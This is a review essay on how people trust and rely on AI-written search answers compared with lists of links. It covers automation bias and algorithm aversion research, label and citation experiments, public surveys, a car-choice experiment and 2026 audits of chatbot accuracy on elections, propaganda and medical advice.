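Psychologists studied a similar problem in cockpits and control rooms, where people supervise machines that are usually right. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

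Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how people used automated advice in a simulated flight task. Students kept a target on course while watching a set of gauges that were always accurate. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the researchers had told them it was not perfect. When the aid missed six events, students who had it responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

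Both errors have counterparts in search. The patient who calls the wrong advice nurse makes an error of omission, because the answer did not mention insurance plans. A traveller makes an error of commission by calling the number in an AI Overview when the airline's own page, just below, shows a different one.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of such experiments and attributed both errors mainly to attention. People monitor a machine less when they have other tasks to do. This happens to both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

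People miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant and they have other tasks to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people handle two manual tasks while an automated system monitored an engine for faults. People caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it kept changing. With no other tasks to do, people caught most failures even when reliability was constant.

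Some of this neglect may be sensible. If a check takes c minutes and catches a share d of errors, and the system is right with probability r, then:

minutes of checking per error caught = c / ((1 − r) × d)

If a check takes two minutes and always works, catching one error takes 20 minutes on average when the system is right 90% of the time and 200 minutes when it is right 99% of the time. *Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) makes a related objection, that nobody should call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would look. But the calculation treats all errors alike, and scammers have more reason to falsify a refund number than a film's release date.

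People can look at evidence that contradicts a machine and still see what the machine led them to expect. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put professional pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire message that other instruments contradicted. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

### When people reject an algorithm and when they prefer one

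Other research seems to show the reverse. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their bonus would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, who in some of the studies was the participant. One task was to predict how well business school applicants would do. In the first study, a clear majority of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, but only about a quarter of those who had seen them, including some bad ones, did. Many rejected the model even after seeing it outperform the human. People appeared to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a model's.

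Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred a machine's advice. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate as advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same estimate, but some participants thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The measure was weight on advice:

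weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), participants averaged 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. On average, then, they moved less than halfway from their first guess toward even the algorithm's advice. At these averages, someone who first guessed 160 pounds and received an estimate of 180 would move to 169 if the estimate came from the algorithm and to 166 if it came from other people.

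The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, and Dietvorst's participants also mostly chose the model if they hadn't seen it make mistakes. People seem to start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker when people chose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

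Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a broader explanation in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies. People tended to prefer AI when they considered it more capable than humans at a task and saw no need to tailor the result to an individual. If either condition failed, they tended to prefer a person. Finding a phone number for refunds or for an advice nurse appears to meet both conditions, although the right nurse number depends on the caller.

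People's trust also depends on how a system presents its accuracy. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (2021) reports three experiments on how far people conform to decisions from an AI or from a human. When people could judge accuracy only by reputation, they overrated the AI's knowledge relative to the human's. When each decision came with a stated likelihood that matched its real accuracy, they no longer did so. A written answer that sounds equally sure of every sentence is closer to the first case.

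Algorithm aversion and automation bias also arise in different circumstances. Dietvorst's participants saw the correct outcomes one by one and had time to judge the model. Skitka's participants were busy and could notice the aid's mistakes only by checking the gauges.

### What carries over to written answers

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people in late 2025 as they used imitation Google pages with an AI Overview above ordinary results. People still looked mostly at the top left of the page and scanned the links much as earlier studies had described, but they engaged significantly more with the AI text. Because that text always came first, the experiment can't show whether people were drawn to it because it was an answer or because it was at the top. Allawati and colleagues also removed the source links from the Overviews, so nobody could open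 a citation.

People probably also carry habits formed on easy questions over to harder ones. Epstein and colleagues say about 86% of searches seek simple facts and argue that the first or second result is reliably right for these, so each search reinforces people's trust in the top of the page. Control-room operators come to trust a machine with a good track record in the same way. Scammers benefit because a reader who has learned to trust a system on capital cities will also trust it for a refund phone number.

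The size of the earlier effects is a poor guide to how much chatbot answers sway people. Most of the large shifts in votes came from people who knew nothing about the candidates and had no stake in the result, and the single answers were quotations or fixed scripts. A chatbot can express doubt, give both sides, or respond when the reader asks where a number came from, which none of these experiments allowed for. Skitka's students also had gauges that were always accurate, while the list below an AI Overview may repeat the same false number.

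Algorithm aversion may carry over least to AI-written answers, because it depends on seeing errors. Dietvorst's participants learned after each forecast whether the model had been right. Someone who follows a written answer often gets no such feedback, or gets it too late. If the answer gives a scammer's phone number for Aldermere's refunds desk, a caller who hears a helpful voice may count the answer as another correct one.

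## Whether people say they trust the answer more than the links

How much people trust an AI-written answer compared with a list of links may depend on its label, format or content. The label is what readers are told about who or what wrote the text. The format is how the information appears, either as a single passage or as a list with a site's name beside each extract. The content is what the text says, including its wording, level of detail and accuracy.

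An experiment that changes the label, format and content of an answer all at once can show which product people prefer, but not why. If the traveller reads "Call Aldermere on this number for refunds" under the heading "AI Overview", and another traveller reads the same sentence without that heading, only the label differs. If the other traveller instead sees the sentence as one extract in a list of ten results, the format differs too. If a chatbot adds a paragraph on what to have ready before ringing, the content also differs. The reason for the preference matters because, according to the comparison view, the format causes misplaced trust, while the effort view depends on readers discounting text that they know an AI wrote.

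### The same text under two labels

Li and Aral tested the effect of the label alone in an experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. That January, they had entered nine queries into an early version of Google's AI Overviews, and they kept the wording of its answers unchanged. Five queries concerned policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, and four concerned public problems, such as how often adults need vaccines. Each participant read all nine answers in random order and rated each on the five-item, seven-point trust scale. Li and Aral recruited the sample to match the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people over 65 made up 9% of it, compared with 22% of US adults.

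Li and Aral showed 814 people the text as an AI answer and told them that generative AI had created it. They showed another 842 people the same text, laid out like a Google featured snippet, and told them that AI had not created it. Neither version had links. The other participants saw AI answers with an extra feature, such as citations.

People who thought they were reading an ordinary search result rated it 0.043 points higher for trust, which is equivalent to one person in 23 raising their rating by one point. The gap in willingness to share the answer with an interested friend was larger, at 0.141 points.

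Both gaps were statistically significant in the main analysis, but only the one for sharing passed a second test, randomisation inference. Li and Aral simulated randomly reassigning participants to groups 500 times and counted how often chance produced a gap at least as large as the real one. This happened 27% of the time for trust, far above the usual 5% limit, and 2.4% of the time for sharing. The average effect of the AI label on trust was the only main result that lost significance under this test.

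The likely reason is that the main analysis treated 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine of them. Someone who gives one high rating tends to give others, so the ratings hold less information than the same number of independent ratings would. Li and Aral still state that people trust AI search less than traditional search on average. The sharing result supports that kind of reluctance, but the trust result alone does not.

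The experiment also can't show whether people trust an answer more than a list, because both groups read a single passage and nobody saw a list. It does test the effort view's premise that readers discount AI text. The discount it found was tiny at best, and a reader who rates an answer a twentieth of a point lower is hardly more cautious about the phone number in it.

The label significantly lowered trust for only one of the nine topics, government policy to fight inflation. With nine topics, one could easily stand out by chance. Google's answer on inflation mistakenly included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes. This is weak evidence that the label made people read more critically, because the vaccine answer also contained an error, an age range much narrower than the one in its source, and the label had no significant effect on trust there.

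People with a college degree, people who worked in technology, Republicans, and frequent users of AI trusted the labelled answers more than others did. Frequent users may have learned that the answers are usually right, or they may use AI often because they trusted it to begin with. If use builds trust, any loss of trust caused by the label has probably shrunk since 2024, because far more people now use these systems.

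### Valid and invalid citations

Another 785 participants saw the AI answers with clickable links to sources. The links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. Both effects narrowly passed the reshuffling test, in which chance produced gaps at least that large 3.0% and 4.4% of the time, respectively.

To test whether the links had to be good, Li and Aral made altered versions of seven answers, each with one bad link. Five had a broken or invalid link, and two had a working link to an irrelevant page. Each participant saw the altered versions of three of the seven answers, chosen at random. Li and Aral left the inflation and vaccine answers out of this comparison because Google's own citations for them were already faulty.

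A broken link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not significant, and made almost no difference to sharing. Citations therefore raised trust about equally whether or not they were all valid. However, the margin of error allows for a loss of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the citations had added. The test was also mild, because the other links in each answer still worked and a broken link looks like any other until someone clicks it. But readers of real answers can't spot a broken link without clicking it either, and the participant in Venkit and colleagues' interviews who assumed that a citation was valid without opening it would not have noticed one.

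Links increased trust most among people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. When there were no links, these groups trusted the AI answers less than other people did.

This result supports the comparison view more than the result about labels does. The AI answer with links scored 0.048 points above the supposed search result without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so adding a few links was enough to cancel whatever penalty the AI label carried. This doesn't show that people prefer AI answers, because a real featured snippet also has a link, which would presumably have raised its score too. It does suggest that readers' suspicion of AI is easy to offset with links, which a system can supply with little effort.

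Other additions had larger effects than the AI label. Highlighting uncertain passages, for example, reduced trust. Participants also saw a randomly generated percentage of users who had supposedly found AI answers on the topic helpful. A low percentage reduced trust by 0.213 points compared with a high one, about five times the effect of the label.

### Three small comparisons with chatbots and AI Overviews

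Studies that let the answers differ have found equal or higher trust in AI, but they are small and used old systems. *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than...* (2024) reports an experiment from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with 199 people in the United States. In January 2024, each person answered three obscure questions, including which country exports the most quartz, with help from what the researchers called an "AI-assistant". Half the participants received text from ChatGPT-3, and the others received text from Google's featured snippets. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer and lost five cents for each wrong one.

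To make some of the recommendations wrong, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a "convincing but incorrect" reply and then inserted the same false detail into the Google snippet. Participants rated their trust after each question, before learning whether they had been right.

Average trust in the two kinds of text did not differ significantly, and neither did the share of people who followed the advice. The paper also reports a sharper fall in trust for ChatGPT after the first question. The test statistic given for that result is 1.01, which is much too small to be significant, so either the number is a misprint or the effect isn't there.

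The CSIRO experiment kept the label and format constant by giving everyone one short answer from an "AI-assistant". Without its name and chat window, ChatGPT's prose did not clearly increase trust. But with about a hundred people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of around half a point or more on a single seven-point rating, which is more than ten times the gap in the label experiment.

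In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that participants trusted health information from ChatGPT more than health information from Google. They brought 21 people into a university laboratory to answer six health questions, three with Google and three with ChatGPT. Participants could search or chat freely until they were satisfied. On a five-point scale, their trust in the information averaged 4.05 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google. They also trusted ChatGPT itself slightly more than Google. The study used the July 2023 version of GPT-4, which could not search the web.

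The two conditions differed in almost every way, including the company, the format, the text and the chance to ask follow-up questions. Interviews afterwards give some idea of which differences mattered. Participants liked how ChatGPT organised an answer, explaining a disease first and then its symptoms. Ten of the 21 said too much commercial information had affected their trust in Google's results. One didn't fully trust ChatGPT because they had previously checked its references and found them all wrong.

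Participants disagreed about how certain an answer should sound. One said words like "maybe" lowered their trust, while another trusted an answer less if it sounded too confident, because health questions are rarely so simple. Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews contain few tentative words, so these overviews should appeal more to the first participant than to the second.

Most participants were of student age, with 15 under 25, and none had a major health problem. Sun and colleagues also did not score the answers for accuracy, so they could not determine whether the extra trust was deserved because ChatGPT's answers were better than what participants found through Google.

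Cordoves (2025) made the comparison closest to what a Google user sees in *Users' Trust Perceptions of AI Search Results*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Central Florida. Cordoves showed the same people screenshots of AI Overviews and of ordinary linked results, and asked how confident they were in each. The difference in confidence depended on what the search was about. This agrees with the variation between topics in the label experiment, so a single average for "AI" and "links" could hide opposite preferences for different searches. Google has changed the model behind its Overviews since the thesis was written in spring 2025.

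| Comparison | Label | Format | Content | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral: AI answer or search result | Differed | One passage in both, with different layouts | Same | Slightly lower for AI, but possibly by chance |
| Li and Aral: AI answer with or without citations | Same | Links added | Same text | Higher with citations |
| *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than...* | Same | Same | Differed | No significant difference |
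| Sun and colleagues | Differed | Differed | Differed | Higher for ChatGPT |
| Cordoves | Differed | Differed | Differed | Depended on the search |

None of these comparisons isolates the difference between a list and an answer, which is what the comparison view is about. To isolate it, researchers would have to present the same facts under the same label, once as a passage and once as separate extracts with their sites' names. If they added extracts that disagree, as a real list might, the content would change as well as the format.

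### What surveys ask and what people reply

Surveys reach many more people than these experiments, and the most recent ones cover products that people actually use, in this case AI-written answers on search pages. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* is based on a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* reports the views of 2,001 British adults.

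Other surveys asked about chatbots or news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* and Press Gazette both give figures from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Price's *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (2026) summarises findings from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which surveyed 7,533 adults in autumn 2025.

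| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | US adults who had seen AI summaries in search results | Trust in the information in those summaries | 53% at least some trust, including 6% "a lot"; 46% not much or none |
| Reuters Institute, June–July 2025 | People in six countries who had seen AI answers to searches | Trust in those answers, with "neither trust nor distrust" as an option | 50% "strongly" or "somewhat" trust |
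| YouGov | British adults | Whether AI search summaries are trustworthy | 42% trustworthy; 35% not |
| *Digital News Report 2026*, in Press Gazette | People in all the countries surveyed | Trust in answers from AI chatbots | About 20%; 6% in the UK |
| *Digital News Report 2026*, in The Decoder | Active users | Trust in AI-generated news | 44% |
| Ofcom, in Price | UK users | AI-generated news compared with human-written content | 57% trust it less |

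In both surveys of people who had seen AI answers in search, about half said they trust them. The surveys found different levels of distrust, probably because their questions differed. In Pew's survey, 46% had little or no trust, and this group and the trusting group add up to 99%, so almost nobody was in between. The Reuters Institute offered a neutral option, which between a quarter and a third of people chose, and at most about a quarter expressed distrust. Many people who have no firm opinion will apparently choose "not much" if a survey makes them pick a side.

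Reported trust also depends on who is surveyed. Only about a fifth of the general public trust answers from chatbots, but 44% of active users trust the news they get from AI. People who have never used a product rarely say they trust it. In 2025, 29% of people in the Reuters Institute's six countries said they trusted ChatGPT. That figure can't be compared directly with the 50% who trusted AI answers in search, because the first includes people who had never heard of ChatGPT and the second leaves out anyone who hadn't seen an AI answer.

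The British figures differ most, at 42% for search summaries and 6% for chatbot answers. Ofcom's *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025) treats the two as separate products. People may trust the summary because it appears at the top of a familiar search page they already trust. But the surveys also differ in date and wording, and the *Digital News Report* is mainly about news, where British people may be especially wary of AI.

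Ofcom found that 57% of people said they trusted AI-generated news less than human-written content, but this finding concerns AI-generated news in general, so it reflects people's reaction to the label. When Li and Aral showed people an actual text, the same label made almost no difference. The two studies covered different countries and subjects, but the contrast suggests that people object to AI authorship more in principle than when they have a plausible paragraph to read.

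None of these figures has a matching rating for ordinary links, so they don't show whether people trust an AI answer more than a list of search results. The nearest comparison is with trust in journalism. Worldwide, 37% of people trust the news in general, almost twice the share who trust chatbot answers. But search results also include shops, forums and government pages, which people who trust the news may not trust.

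### Why people use answers they say they distrust

Many more people read AI summaries than trust them a lot. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries at the top* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults said in February 2026 that they read these summaries and 30% said they did not. Unless opinion changed enormously in the six months between the surveys, most of those readers are not among the 6% who trust the summaries a lot.

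Some of the apparent contradiction may come from combining different people, since those who say they distrust AI summaries may largely be the 30% who don't read them. Reading a summary is also a weak form of reliance, because the reader can still ignore it.

The reasons people give suggest that much of the rest is deliberate. Respondents told the Reuters Institute that AI answers saved time and were "usually close to what I'm looking for". The report calls this satisficing, which Keane and colleagues also suspected in people who clicked the first search result. Many respondents also said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. Someone who uses AI for recipes but distrusts it on medicines might honestly tell a pollster either that they trust it or that they don't.

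People's accounts of their own judgement are also a poor guide to how they perform. Price reports that 81% of people in Ofcom's survey said they could recognise advertising, but only 52% correctly identified the paid results on a page of search results. People who say they treat AI answers with caution may similarly overestimate how cautious they are.

Even within one experiment, trust ratings can be only weakly related to behaviour. Li and Aral report that people who trusted an AI answer more spent less time on it, which they read as a possible sign of less critical evaluation. The effect was real but very small. Each extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page where most people spent more than half a minute, and trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in time. In Sun and colleagues' health study, participants trusted ChatGPT more than Google but were no more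 inclined to use it for future health questions, with average scores of 3.52 and 3.57 out of five.

A person can also have good reason to act on something they don't much trust. Let p be the reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that would catch any error. Acting without checking makes sense when:

(1 − p) × L < c

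Suppose the traveller has little trust in AI answers and thinks one in five is wrong. A wrong number would waste ten minutes, and finding the right page on the airline's site would take three. Ringing without checking would waste 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, which is less time than the check would take, so the traveller rings.

The calculation goes wrong if a scammer may answer the phone, because the traveller could then lose the money in their bank account. Even if the estimate of how often AI makes mistakes (p) were accurate, the traveller would be making a bad bet because they have misjudged the possible loss (L). Teaching people to trust AI less would change p but would not correct that misjudgement.

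## What people decide when the answer is wrong

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest direct comparison so far between decisions based on AI answers and those based on lists of links. The Microsoft Research team randomly assigned people to either an AI answer tool or a search engine.

### Choosing between two cars

Participants imagined running a city delivery service and needing a vehicle that held a lot but was easy to park. In each of five tasks, they compared two SUVs and had to choose the one with the higher ratio of cargo space, with the rear seats folded down, to length. One group used a search engine built on Bing, which returned links with short descriptions. The other used a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5, which replied in prose without citations and did not allow follow-up questions. The experiment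 ran in spring 2023, before researchers could build on an AI system that searched the web.

The first four tasks paired popular SUVs at random. The fifth was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because GPT-3.5 often gave that car's cargo space with the seats up. This mistake made the car with more cargo space appear to have less.

| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
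| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Average searches per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choice on the first four tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Right choice on the Toyota task | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of five | 4.41 | 3.10 |

Both groups rated their results as highly reliable, with no detectable difference between them, although about half of the AI group had just received a wrong answer.

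Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 90 people, but their statistics fit an analysis of about 80, with 51 using the AI tool and 29 using the search engine. If those counts are right, only two people in the search group got the Toyota task wrong.

In the AI group, all 27 people who received a wrong answer to the Toyota task chose the wrong car, and the other 24, who received a right answer, chose the right car. The over-reliance rate was 100% and the under-reliance rate was zero. A sample of 27 is small, but if the true over-reliance rate were 90%, the chance of all 27 people following the wrong answer would be only about 6%.

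The people who chose correctly were lucky in how they searched. Of the 30 who made a single search, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of those had pasted in the task's question. The seven who got a right answer had mostly put the question in their own words. All 11 people who made four or more searches got accurate replies. But nobody who received a wrong answer looked up either car again, so nobody caught the error and corrected it.

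This is strong evidence that people will follow a wrong answer, but weaker evidence that a list of search results would have protected them from the same error. The search group never saw GPT-3.5's false figure. Their search engine often led them to pages that compared the two cars, and those pages were evidently accurate. The 93% therefore measures how well people choose when they have good pages, and it is consistent with the shared-web view.

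The setting also made it easy to follow the tool. Participants earned $4 for finishing, and none of them had to drive the car they picked. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer. They point out that random assignment would spread such people evenly between the groups, but a list of links contains no single answer to repeat, so the misunderstanding would have lowered accuracy mainly in the AI group.

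### How many wrong answers cancel out the benefit

The AI tool did slightly better on the easy tasks and much worse on the hard one, so which tool gives more right choices overall depends on how common hard tasks are. Let h be the share of tasks like the Toyota one. The AI tool gains 95.3 − 92.3 = 3 percentage points on each easy task and loses 93 − 47 = 46 points on each hard one. The two tools are equally accurate when:

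3 × (1 − h) = 46 × h

h = 3 / (3 + 46) ≈ 6%

If more than about 6% of tasks are of the hard kind, people make more right choices with the search engine.

The break-even figure is only illustrative, because the 3-point gain was not statistically significant. If the true gain were zero, the search engine would do better overall if there were any hard tasks, and if the gain were 6 points, the break-even would be about 12%. The Toyota task also didn't always produce a wrong answer. If every answer had been wrong and everyone had followed it, the loss would have been 93 points instead of 46, and the break-even would have been about 3%.

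People who follow every AI answer are wrong as often as the answers are. Whether a task is easy or hard, an AI tool therefore makes them more accurate only if its answers are wrong less often than their own choices would be with a list. At the 6% break-even in the car experiment, people using the AI tool and people using a list would both get about 7.7% of their choices wrong.

The AI tool also saved people 1.8 minutes per task. If 10% of tasks are hard, people using the AI tool would make about 1.9 more wrong choices over 100 tasks than people using the search engine, but they would finish 180 minutes sooner, saving roughly an hour and a half for each extra mistake.

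### How often current answers are wrong

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current systems make fewer mistakes. How many fewer depends on the questions and on what the auditors count as a mistake.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from questions about voting, which Americans asked AI systems before the November 2026 midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) audited seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit's researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They found outdated or inaccurate facts in about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

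McQue (2026) reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an article for NPR, the US public radio network. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

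De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, ran a similar test in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism. They asked six models, with web search on, 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states. They chose states with recent rule changes or court cases, so their questions were harder than average. They asked each question only once per language, though a model can answer the same question differently the next time.

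*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of AI Overviews that the AI company Oumi carried out for the *New York Times*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, and had another AI model judge whether each Overview was right. Google objected that people don't ask such questions and that some of SimpleQA's answers are wrong.

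Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a company called Forum AI found a higher error rate when it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news topics, including elections.

| Audit in 2026 | Questions | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | A stated fact that was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
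| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | An error that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline | 5.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
| Webb, early 2026 | Difficult facts, in AI Overviews | A wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg, May | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

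The first two rows describe the same answers. More than two-fifths of the errors, but fewer than half, were serious enough to make someone miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. If the October sample is typical, a person who followed every answer would go seriously wrong about once in 17 questions.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 7.7% from the car experiment, because that figure is how often car shoppers went wrong with a list in 2023. The choice of definition would also decide which format did better, since 13.9% is above 7.7% and 5.9% is below it. Someone who looks up a postal voting deadline through a list may also land on an old page, and none of these audits measured how often that happens. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* likewise notes that Oumi's audit did not test whether people would have found better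 answers in the ordinary results.

Overviews also seem to be wrong less often. On 158 questions that Webb could compare across two versions of Google's Gemini model, the share of wrong Overviews fell from 11% in late 2025 to 6% in early 2026. Google has since released newer models.

### Guessing when the fact is missing

A system that doesn't have a fact can decline to answer, which sends the reader elsewhere, or it can guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers this in a November assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. At its highest effort setting, the model guessed on 59% of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, a name that makes it easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The actual relation is:

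share of questions answered wrongly = (1 − share answered correctly) × hallucination rate

If a model with that rate answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 12 of the other 20 and decline to answer about 8. Only one other model scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test's measure of factual knowledge. A model that can search the web may also find facts it didn't learn in training.

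The rate matters because people in the car experiment followed whatever answer the tool gave, so each guess in place of a refusal would have led to a wrong decision. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes tests by the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, in which chatbots rarely told users when they lacked information about UK government services. The tests used fairly small or old models, and many answers were correct, but quality varied most on specialised and less common questions.

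### Why some questions go wrong more often

Answers about voting go wrong partly because the rules change while old pages stay online. Minnesota once required a witness to an absentee ballot to be a notary or a registered voter in the state. The state changed the law in 2024 to allow any adult US citizen, but de la Fuente and colleagues found that models still gave the old rule. On a question about postal ballots in Pennsylvania, all six models missed a 2025 court ruling in at least one of the two languages tested and gave the answer that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a ballot.

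Voting rules also vary by place and circumstance. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and polling locations differ across the country, and that an answer for the wrong state can cause someone to miss a deadline. Ohio had some of the worst results in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, with outdated or inaccurate information in 28% of responses. Models often simplified what happens when someone moves, misses the deadline to change their address and then votes at the wrong polling place.

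An answer can easily leave out a condition, especially when the person asking doesn't know it exists. Utah asks for a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but officials can check the voter's signature if the number is missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. Shah and Bender's advice-nurse example has the same problem.

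Responses without any citation, which probably came from training alone rather than a search, were accurate and complete only a third of the time, compared with 71% for English questions overall. Spanish responses were outdated or inaccurate more often than English ones (18% versus 12%), and they more often left out a step or an exception.

Questions whose right answer is "no" seem to be harder than those whose right answer is "yes". *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested nine systems in China and found this pattern in search engines, chatbots and AI Overviews. All three kinds were about equally accurate when they gave a definite answer, but chatbots gave uncertain answers much more often. Counting uncertain answers as errors therefore makes chatbots look worse, even though an uncertain answer may protect a reader who would follow any confident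 one.

Questions that assume something false test this weakness more severely. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by people aligned with them. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. One of the latter asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July.

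This audit is one of the few that compared AI answers with lists of search results. On average, chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries above the results left it unchallenged more often than the results did. Products varied widely. Google's Overviews corrected most of the stories, while Bing's summaries failed to correct most of those they addressed.

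The scoring probably made the lists look better than they were. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page could pass with one accurate link among several false ones, and a reader could still have clicked a false one. Some AI answers were almost as hard to use. Meta's chatbot repeated one false claim and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that the claim lacked official confirmation. Google also objected that these queries are rare. That is true of propaganda questions, but it doesn't make the comparison between formats less informative.

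Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found in separate work that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. A small airline's refund phone number fits that description because the airline may publish it on only one page, change it without notice and use different numbers in different countries, while dozens of directories list unverified numbers.

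### Medical advice that people didn't use

People in the car experiment used whatever answer they got, but a much larger trial found that people can also fail to use a correct one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. One described a student who suddenly developed a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

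Some participants used one of three chatbots, built on the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most of them meant searching the internet or relying on what they already knew. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and a separate group of doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. All groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time.

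Some of the loss came from the questions people asked. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, people began by giving only part of the necessary information. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing a brain haemorrhage, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also often left out correct suggestions from the chatbots, which is under-reliance as defined for the car experiment. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final response. So participants left out the right suggestion in nearly half or more of the conversations that contained one.

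The chatbots usually suggested several conditions, and only 34.0% of their suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions people then named, 38.7% were relevant, so people did only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. This fits poorly with the comparison view, according to which people judge better when they can see several candidates. However, a list of diseases gives readers less to compare than a list of web pages, because it has no domain names or dates.

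The results probably differ from those of the car experiment because the tasks were different. GPT-3.5 named one car, and participants only had to click on it. The medical chatbots needed details that people didn't think to give, and then left them with several conditions to weigh. A question about a refund number is much closer to the car task, because the answer is one short item that a person can use immediately.

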